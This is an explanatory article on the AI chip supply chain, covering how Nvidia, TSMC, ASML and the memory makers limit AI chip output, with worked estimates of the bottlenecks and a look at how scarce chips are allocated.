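# Nvidia, TSMC and the AI chip supply chain: how it limits the pace of AI and how it could be used to slow or steer it

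## How an AI chip is made and by whom

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most widely used are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, an American company that designs its chips but owns no factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the silicon. Three companies supply the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers rely on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. With so few firms involved, trouble at one can reduce the world's supply of AI chips, and a government with authority over one can influence who gets them. The United States has used such authority against China since 2022.

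### Why AI developers want more chips

Developers spend compute (computing power) on training models, on running them for users, and on research experiments. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of that speed would finish the run in about nine days, and one thousand would need three months.

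Running the finished model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, which is little computation for one answer but a great deal for hundreds of millions of users. Experiments take more computation, since a developer tries many ideas in smaller training runs before committing to a large one. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the database *AI Chip Sales*, calls the total quantity of AI chips a key factor in the field's ability to do all of this.

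Newer AI chips do far more work than older ones, so Epoch AI converts chip counts to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of eight-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. The world total was above 15 million in January 2026, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By May it was around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

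### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300, a leading AI chip, brought in most of the company's AI revenue at the start of 2026. It combines two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with eight stacks of memory.

The first step is design, which usually takes two years or more. Engineers describe the circuits in code, and software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens helps them turn this into a layout of many billions of transistors. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), 31,000 of its roughly 42,000 employees work in research and development, and the company aims to complete a new generation of data centre products every year. It therefore has several designs in progress at once. Design is the step with the most competitors. AMD sells rival GPUs, Google and Amazon design the TPU and Trainium chips, and Huawei designs AI chips in China.

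The layout then goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and TSMC makes most of its own masks. A full set takes weeks to produce and can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a late design error is expensive to fix.

Once the masks are ready, TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it, etch or deposit material along that pattern, then repeat the process for the next layer. The whole sequence takes a thousand or more steps and three to four months. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Inside ASML's EUV machine, a laser strikes some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning the tin into plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.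 Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. For coarser layers, chipmakers use older machines, which the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also sell.

TSMC makes the B300 with a process from its 5 nm generation. The B300's successor, Rubin, which Nvidia recently began shipping, uses a 3 nm process. These names refer to generations of technology, not to the size of any particular feature of the chip.

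Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. The maker takes chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, thins them, stacks them up to twelve high and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. A base die at the bottom of the stack links the memory to the processor. In HBM4, the newest generation, the base die has become a logic chip that is hard to make. Samsung makes its version on its own 4 nm process, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Making HBM takes around half a year from the first wafer to the finished stack.

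The logic dies and memory are then packaged together. In TSMC's CoWoS process, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections between them short and dense enough. The work takes several weeks, and TSMC does nearly all of it, although SemiMedia has reported that the packaging firms ASE and SPIL picked up overflow orders for AI chips using their own techniques.

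Chips are tested both before and after packaging. Probes check each die while it is still on the wafer, because one bad die could ruin a package that also holds eight good memory stacks. The finished package then goes through longer tests under power and heat, on equipment mainly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States.

Finally, contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers, typically within weeks. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. Data centres often receive a whole rack at a time. In one design from Blackwell, the B300's chip family, Nvidia connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled rack. The customer still needs a building and enough electricity to run the rack.

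Even without a queue, it can take more than half a year to get from a blank wafer to a running server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that a chip uses its logic wafer 12 weeks before it is sold and its HBM and CoWoS capacity eight weeks before. Queues can add much more time. Nvidia has at times faced lead times of over 12 months, and it places non-cancellable orders and pays deposits to secure supply ahead of demand.

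### Market shares and what they count

Published figures for Nvidia's share differ largely because they measure different things. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives Nvidia over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips. In Epoch AI's components data, Nvidia accounts for over 75% of HBM consumption by value in late 2025. The computing-power figure covers chips from several years, while the HBM figure covers one recent period of production, when Nvidia was shipping chips with a lot of memory.

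Measuring by spending would give different shares again. Epoch AI values an Nvidia chip at the price the customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit, but it has valued a Google TPU at the price Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. The same amount of computing power therefore tends to have a higher dollar value when Nvidia sells it. Unit counts are a weak measure of AI capability because they give a small, old chip the same weight as a B300.

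Estimates of market share for foundries, the companies that make chips to other companies' designs, depend most on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* both count revenue from every kind of chip, including those for phones and cars, and give TSMC almost the same share. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts a far lower share because IDC also counts packaging firms and companies that manufacture their own designs. None of these figures covers AI chips alone. TSMC dominates AI chip manufacturing more than its overall share suggests, because AI chips need the 3 nm and 5 nm processes, and TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for those, according to Epoch AI.

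| Step | Share | What it counts | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia over 60% | Computing power of AI chips | Early 2026, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* |
| Chip design | Nvidia over 75% | HBM consumption, by value | Late 2025, Epoch AI |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Foundry revenue, all chips | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
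| Wafer fabrication | TSMC 73% | Foundry revenue, all chips | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC 44% | IDC's wider foundry market | 2026 forecast, Zeng |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC nearly all | Production capacity | 2024–25, Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | Machines sold | ASML is the only seller |

The ranking of HBM suppliers is less settled. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, down from 64% a year earlier, while Samsung had 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based its estimate on regional export statistics, so it is less precise than figures from company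 accounts. There are still three suppliers, whichever one leads. For mask making, testing and server assembly, market shares for AI chips alone are not as clear.

### Why so few firms can do it

A leading-edge chip factory, or fab, costs on the order of $20 billion, and its owner has to keep it running near capacity to recover the money before the next process arrives. This favours companies that already have customers. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 79% of its wafer revenue coming from processes of 7 nm and finer. A newcomer would have to spend at a similar rate for years before selling anything. More money doesn't get fabs running quickly either. Memory prices have soared, yet Counterpoint expects most of the major new memory fabs to begin production only in 2028, according to *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*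 (凤凰网, 2026).

Know-how is harder to buy than buildings. A fab's output depends on its yield, the fraction of dies that work, and engineers raise yield by finding and removing defects during production. A textbook approximation is

yield ≈ e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre yields about 90%, and an AI die of eight square centimetres about 45%. Double the defects, and the phone chip still yields 82% while the AI die falls to 20%. Designers soften the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off broken ones, but large dies remain much less forgiving.

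Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor. They show that other firms can make 2 nm transistors, but not that they can make large AI dies in volume at a tolerable cost, and Counterpoint describes Samsung's progress on leading-edge yield as gradual. Even experienced leaders have yield problems. Nvidia had to write down low-yielding Blackwell material in its 2025 fiscal year. Changing foundry is also slow, because the designer must adapt the chip to the new process and qualify it again. Nvidia lists the expense and delay of qualifying a new foundry among its business risks.

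ASML relies on suppliers that have no competitors in their fields. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and Trumpf makes the high-power lasers, both in Germany. ASML and its partners spent about two decades turning EUV from a laboratory method into a production machine, and neither Nikon nor Canon ever brought a competing machine to market. A new competitor would have to reproduce the suppliers' work as well as ASML's.

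Nvidia's advantage lies partly in software. Programmers use its GPUs for general computing through CUDA, a platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006 and that runs on all its GPUs. Two decades of AI code, libraries and training courses are built around CUDA, so a buyer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retune programs that already work. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. The company counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes a Forbes passage that puts the number for CUDA at over 4 million.

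CUDA protects Nvidia less well against its largest customers, because Google and Amazon can afford to write software for their own chips. Those chips provide most of the computing power that doesn't come from Nvidia's. Their success has done little to diversify the rest of the supply chain, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all buy from TSMC and the same three memory makers. In the second half of 2025, these four companies used nearly all of the world's HBM.

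### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. According to Epoch AI, HBM has been the main bottleneck since 2025. A designer short of HBM gains nothing from extra logic wafers, which would sit in storage until more memory arrived. The bottleneck shifts as suppliers expand and designs change.

A step in the supply chain is a *chokepoint* if so few suppliers can perform it that whoever controls them can deny it to others. The step need not be scarce. EUV lithography is the clearest case. Even if ASML had unsold machines, a chipmaker that the Dutch government barred from buying them would have no other supplier.

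The same step can be both a bottleneck and a chokepoint, and a bottleneck can also depend on a chokepoint further up the chain. Memory makers also use EUV machines, and Visible Alpha (2026) describes SK Hynix's investment in them as a push to stay ahead in advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI notes reports that large customers, desperate for HBM, have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and for the ASML machines to equip them. Such offers can eventually relieve the memory shortage, but the buyers would still depend on ASML. If ASML refused to sell new machines, those already in the fabs would keep running, so the refusal would affect later expansion much more than this quarter's supply of chips.

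## Finding the component that limits chip output

The number of AI chips the industry can make depends on whichever component runs out first. One B300 takes two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a CoWoS packaging wafer. If Nvidia has enough dies and memory for a million chips but packaging for only half a million, it gets half a million at most. As a formula,

output = packaging yield × min(good dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, package places),

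where packaging yield is the fraction of assembled packages that work. It multiplies the whole expression because a failed package takes its dies and memory with it.

### A worked example

The B200, the B300's predecessor, has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, and the B300 keeps that layout. Chipmakers lose about 3 mm at the edge of a 300 mm wafer, which leaves a disc 294 mm across. Rectangles fill a circle badly, so the usual approximation subtracts a term for the incomplete dies around the rim:

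dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A),

where d is the usable diameter and A the area of a die. The answer is 62. Epoch AI puts the yield of dies this large between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. One wafer therefore provides about 37 good dies, enough for 18.6 B300s.

For packaging, Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the parts that sit on it, then counts how many interposers fit on a wafer. Two dies side by side measure roughly 52 by 31 mm. Each HBM stack measures 11 by 11 mm, and with four stacks along each long edge, the interposer is a square about 54 mm on a side. Sixteen of these squares fit on a wafer in a regular grid. Chen (2026) reports a packaging yield above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*.

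The teardown in TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found that each stack in the B300 holds 36 gigabytes (GB), so the chip's eight stacks hold 288 GB. Estimates of HBM supply are in dollars, so comparing them with what each chip needs requires a price for that memory. At Epoch AI's central estimate of $15 per GB, it costs $4,320 per chip.

The table compares these needs with Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in the last quarter of 2025. The CoWoS figure assumes steady growth from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a month at the end of 2025.

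| Component | World supply, Q4 2025 | One wafer or one chip | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic wafers | 640,000 wafers | 18.6 chips per wafer | 11.7 million B300s |
| CoWoS packaging | About 190,000 wafers | 16 chips per wafer | 3.0 million B300s |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $4,320 per chip | 2.5 million B300s |

If all of this had gone into B300s, memory would have limited production to about 2.5 million chips, and there would have been more than four times as many logic dies as Nvidia could use. Packaging was only slightly less scarce than memory, so a small change in supply or chip design can make it the bottleneck. The B200, for example, has the same layout but only 192 GB of memory. If the industry had made B200s instead, there would have been enough HBM for 3.8 million chips but only enough packaging for 3.0 million.

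### How Epoch AI estimates component use

No company publishes the number of wafers that go into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from sales. For 2025, it first divides each designer's AI revenue by average selling prices to get a number of chips. It then counts each component as used before the chip shipped, about 16 weeks earlier for logic dies and eight weeks earlier for HBM and packaging. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Without this shift, the calculation would compare those chips with the larger supply of later months and understate AI's share.

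Sales figures also leave out chips that a designer has made but not yet sold. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI adds an estimate of these chips by dividing the value of the inventory on each company's balance sheet by the manufacturing cost per chip. The correction matters because Nvidia alone held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Some of that inventory was unfinished chips with a logic die but no memory, and Epoch AI has to assume how much. It doesn't make this correction for Google and Amazon, so it probably slightly understates their use.

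Epoch AI then multiplies the chip counts by the amount of each component a chip needs, as in the B300 example, and divides by world supply. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and assumed wafer prices, then scales it up to include the roughly 10% that other foundries make. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it starts from Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

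Almost all these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a low, a central and a high value, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks random values within those ranges, calculates the shares and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form its uncertainty range. An error in the chip counts would raise or lower all three shares together, so the ranking of the components is more reliable than any one percentage.

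Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm logic wafers.

Epoch AI's quarterly explorer gives a lower figure for packaging than its annual estimate, roughly 80–85% for most of 2025, mainly because TSMC expanded capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% as new lines opened faster than their use grew. The annual estimate covers a window that starts around November 2024, so it includes the months when packaging was nearly full and misses the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was highest. The explorer also uses a shorter lag for logic, about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14), because it counts a wafer when TSMC ships it.

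Epoch AI attributes the remaining 15% or so of CoWoS capacity to some mix of designers it doesn't track, idle lines and errors in its own model, so it isn't necessarily spare. JP Morgan's estimates give some idea of the size of those errors. Its figure for Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 is within 3% of Epoch AI's, but its figure for Google's chips in 2025 is nearly a fifth higher, perhaps because it includes chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

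### Why a small share makes a softer limit

Most 3–5 nm wafers in 2025 went into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. An AI chip designer that needs more logic wafers can therefore get them by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's existing capacity, without waiting for a new fab.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that smartphones will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Redirecting a quarter of those would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. For Rubin, that is only about six GPUs per wafer, a third of the figure in the B300 example, even though SemiAnalysis describes Rubin as having the same basic layout of two very large dies and eight HBM stacks. The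 difference is probably partly because a Rubin system also needs 3 nm wafers for its ordinary processors and network switches.

Outbidding other buyers for a component does little to raise total AI chip output when AI firms already use nearly all of it. If Google had outbid Nvidia for CoWoS packaging in early 2025, Google would have had more chips and Nvidia fewer, with little change in the total. More output required new packaging lines. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the equipment for those lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

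HBM supply is slightly more flexible, because memory makers can convert production of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. They also estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to almost 80% of 2026 HBM demand. Because HBM needs more wafer area, the wafers used for that memory would make only about a quarter more HBM, and the makers would still need equipment to stack and connect the chips. Ordinary memory has also become about as profitable as HBM, so they have little reason to convert unless AI firms pay more than they do now.

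Epoch AI notes that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out, which is better evidence of a shortage than the four designers' large share of HBM. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so AI designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by sales, so its figures would omit unsold memory. The four designers' share rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025 partly because US export controls removed Chinese buyers from the market.

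### From packaging to memory to 3 nm wafers

According to analysts' figures that Epoch AI collected, TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines could process only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Capacity more than doubled during 2024, and AI chip designers used almost all of it. Packaging was the clearest bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

TSMC then expanded packaging while designers put more memory in each chip, from 80 GB of HBM in the H100 to 288 GB in the B300. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market roughly doubled. By the last quarter, the four designers were using 97% of the HBM supply. Packaging also showed signs of slack in mid-2025, when stocks of an older form of CoWoS built up, although the newer form that Blackwell needs stayed scarce.

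In 2026 the leading designers all moved to 3 nm. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin use it, and so do many of the processors and network chips around them. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI products would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. As that share rises, less capacity is left for AI firms to win by outbidding phone makers, and the soft limit of 2025 becomes a hard one. TSMC cannot add capacity quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chipmaking machines stand. It has to finish new buildings before it can install more machines.

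Wafers made at 3 nm are not the bottleneck for every AI chip. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026, and Blackwell uses TSMC's 5 nm generation. For a Blackwell chip such as the B300, memory or packaging can still run out first.

The evidence on packaging also changed during the year. In March, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. They noted that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make, and that customers could use other suppliers, such as Intel or the packaging firm Amkor. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which would make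 sense only if some customers could get wafers but not the packaging for them.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September TSMC was short of 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS packaging capacity at the same time. The case that 3 nm wafers limit output is strongest for the newest chips. For the industry as a whole, public figures are too rough to rank wafers, packaging and memory with confidence.

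### Capacity and prices in late 2026

In July, TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept that budget in October, when it raised its sales forecast. Between 70% and 80% of the budget goes to advanced processes, and another 10–20% goes to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. 张's *台积电法说会* reports an average forecast of about $75 billion for investment in 2027.

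TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) cites supply chain sources who put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and expected prices to rise by up to 15% in the second half of the year. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, but it is still expanding 3 nm by converting 5 nm machines and building new fabs. According to 张, a fab in Tainan will start production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. Even the first will take time to reach full output, so the new fabs will add little capacity before the middle of 2027.

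Some phone and AI chips will move to TSMC's 2 nm process, where capacity is rising toward 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, and estimates differ a good deal. The figures that Epoch AI used for the end of 2026 look low compared with newer ones from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) and from the bank Mizuho, as reported in TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

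| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, forecast | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, forecast | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2026, forecast | 140,000 | Mizuho, in TechNews |
| 2027, forecast | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028, plan | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

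At 16 B300s per wafer, the gap between 90,000 and 140,000 wafers is about 800,000 B300s a month, so which component looks scarce can depend on the source an analyst uses. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that the company might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS.

The largest price effects have been in memory. The four designers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, of which $31.5 billion went to HBM. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that in 2026 Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion investment budget to higher component prices, and Meta raised its own budget by $10 billion for the same reason. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which compares with about 68% at TSMC.

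Most of the major new memory fabs are not due until 2028, and memory demand per chip will keep rising until then. Rubin has the same amount of HBM as the B300, but it uses HBM4, which is harder to make. Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to need about four times as much HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

### Tight markets and binding limits

For any one chip design, only the scarcest component limits output, unless two run out together. The test is whether one more unit of a component would lead to more finished chips within the period in question. Signs of a tight market, such as full order books, rising prices and long delivery times, are not enough to identify the limiting component. They can appear in several parts of the supply chain at once, because buyers order matching quantities of everything they need.

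Inventories are often the best evidence of which component limits output. If logic dies pile up while memory makers ship everything they produce, memory is the limit. But a large inventory doesn't always mean a part is plentiful, because buyers also hoard parts they fear running out of. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the raw materials Nvidia held for its GPUs in January 2026, partly on the grounds that companies are more likely to buy scarce parts early. Finished chips can also pile up for reasons unrelated to components. Nvidia reportedly had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 that it hoped to sell in China once it had export licences.

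Orders are weaker evidence, because customers who expect a shortage ask for more than they need. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast but not the sum of them. TSMC makes its own, lower estimate and checks whether data centres are ready for the chips.

### Electricity and data centres

Some analysts think electricity or data centre construction will hold AI back before chip supply does. Neither has much effect on the number of chips TSMC can make, but both affect how many of them customers can switch on:

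new chips in use = min(chips delivered, new power supply ÷ power per chip).

A B300 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. If cooling, networking and other equipment bring the total to 2 kilowatts per chip, the 2.5 million B300s made in one quarter in the worked example would need 5 gigawatts of new power supply. If utilities and builders could provide only 4 gigawatts, half a million of those chips would have to wait for power.

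A power shortage would therefore leave finished chips in warehouses, and buyers would start to postpone deliveries. A shortage of buildings would have the same effect, but the sites would look different. Completed halls without a grid connection indicate a lack of power, while connected sites without halls indicate slow construction. If chips are the limit, powered halls stand empty. Rents for working chips would rise whether silicon or electricity was short, so the rising rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which Chiam and colleagues cite as a sign of scarce computing power, don't show which is missing.

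The public evidence for 2026 suggests that chips, not power, are the limit. TSMC told analysts in January that the big cloud companies had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that its own wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. It later sent a team to inspect data centre sites and power supply in the United States. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that TSMC said in October that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for power and for its customers' finances. Chiam and colleagues, who sell research on the industry, also describe power as an earlier constraint that gave way to a shortage of silicon.

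TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, and it has not published its team's findings. But it would lose a great deal by building fabs for chips that nobody could power. Its inspections covered the United States, so they provide little evidence about power elsewhere, and particular sites could face long delays even if the national picture is favourable.

The outlook for 2027 is less clear. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter than in 2026. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei said on the same call that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. If chip supply grew faster than grid connections, power would become the limit even if chips stayed expensive.

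### EUV machines

EUV machines may limit chip output after 2027. For now, TSMC is shorter of cleanroom space than of machines to put in it. A sign that EUV machines had become the limit would be finished cleanrooms standing partly empty while their owners wait for ASML to deliver them. A general shortage of chipmaking equipment would not be enough evidence, because a fab can also wait for etching, testing or packaging tools.

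Equipment supply shows some early signs of strain. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. In October it again said it was planning ahead with them but described equipment supply as tight, without singling out EUV. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether rivals might take the extra machines. TSMC does not plan to adopt High-NA EUV, ASML's more precise next generation, until 2030, so the fabs it is building now will depend on the current type.

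The risk of a shortfall in ASML's output is greatest around 2028, when TSMC's new 3 nm and 2 nm fabs and the memory makers' new plants will all need equipment. A shortfall would limit the supply of both logic dies and HBM, so AI firms could not get around it by designing chips with less memory. They could outbid phone and PC makers for the output of existing machines, but AI chips may already be using most of it by then.

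## Working out who gets the chips when supply is short

Buyers compete for a short supply in two stages. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Google compete for wafers, memory and packaging, and then cloud companies and AI developers compete for the finished chips. Most of the supply at each stage goes to customers who secured it months or years in advance, so neither stage works like an auction.

### Reservations, prepayments and commitments

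A designer can reserve capacity, which means that TSMC or a memory maker sets aside part of its future output for that customer. The supplier usually wants something in return, because the customer may change its mind after the supplier has bought machines for the order. The customer can prepay, which gives the supplier cash to spend on equipment. It can also make a purchase commitment, which requires little or no money at first but obliges it to take the goods, or compensate the supplier, even if its own sales collapse.

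Nvidia relies mainly on commitments. In October 2025 it had $50.3 billion in commitments and $3.5 billion in prepaid supply agreements, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. A year later its commitments were almost eight times as large. The table combines figures from Fortune (2026), the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing.

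| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Fortune |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | Fortune |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | Nvidia |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | secwatch.observer |

Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold in its latest quarter, so $390 billion covers more than three years of purchases at that rate. Memory accounts for much of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports $160 billion in memory commitments for August, more than four times the revenue of the whole HBM market in 2025, although the figure may include other kinds of memory. A smaller chip designer that can't promise to buy several years of output has to compete for what is left.

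These promises are risky for the buyer. In early 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and components it had agreed to buy, after the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China.

### Price and the seller's choice of customer

Price plays a fairly small part in deciding who gets chips. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up about 13% of an AI chip's component cost, so the 15% rise expected in TSMC's 3 nm prices would add only about 2% to that cost, or about half a percent of the selling price at Nvidia's margins.

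TSMC could therefore charge AI firms much more without losing many orders. It probably keeps prices lower because phone makers buy the same wafers and can't absorb such increases as easily. A steep price increase would also give every customer a stronger reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

Nvidia doesn't raise its prices enough to eliminate the queue for its chips. In August, the company told investors that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs, and acknowledged "certain supply constraints". When a seller can't supply everyone willing to pay its price, it has to choose among them.

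Nvidia doesn't publish its rules for allocating chips. The first cloud companies with working Rubin racks were CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Nvidia has a good commercial reason to serve customers with powered buildings first, because they can use the chips sooner. It also has a strategic reason to supply CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips but don't design any, and so depend on Nvidia much more than Google does. In the latest quarter, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data centre companies) bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion.

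Export rules limit whom Nvidia can sell to. Its forecast for the current quarter includes no revenue from data centre computing products in China. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it might have sold in China, so the rules change who gets the chips much more than how many TSMC makes. The exceptions are products like the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could not easily sell elsewhere.

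### Nvidia's results and leadership

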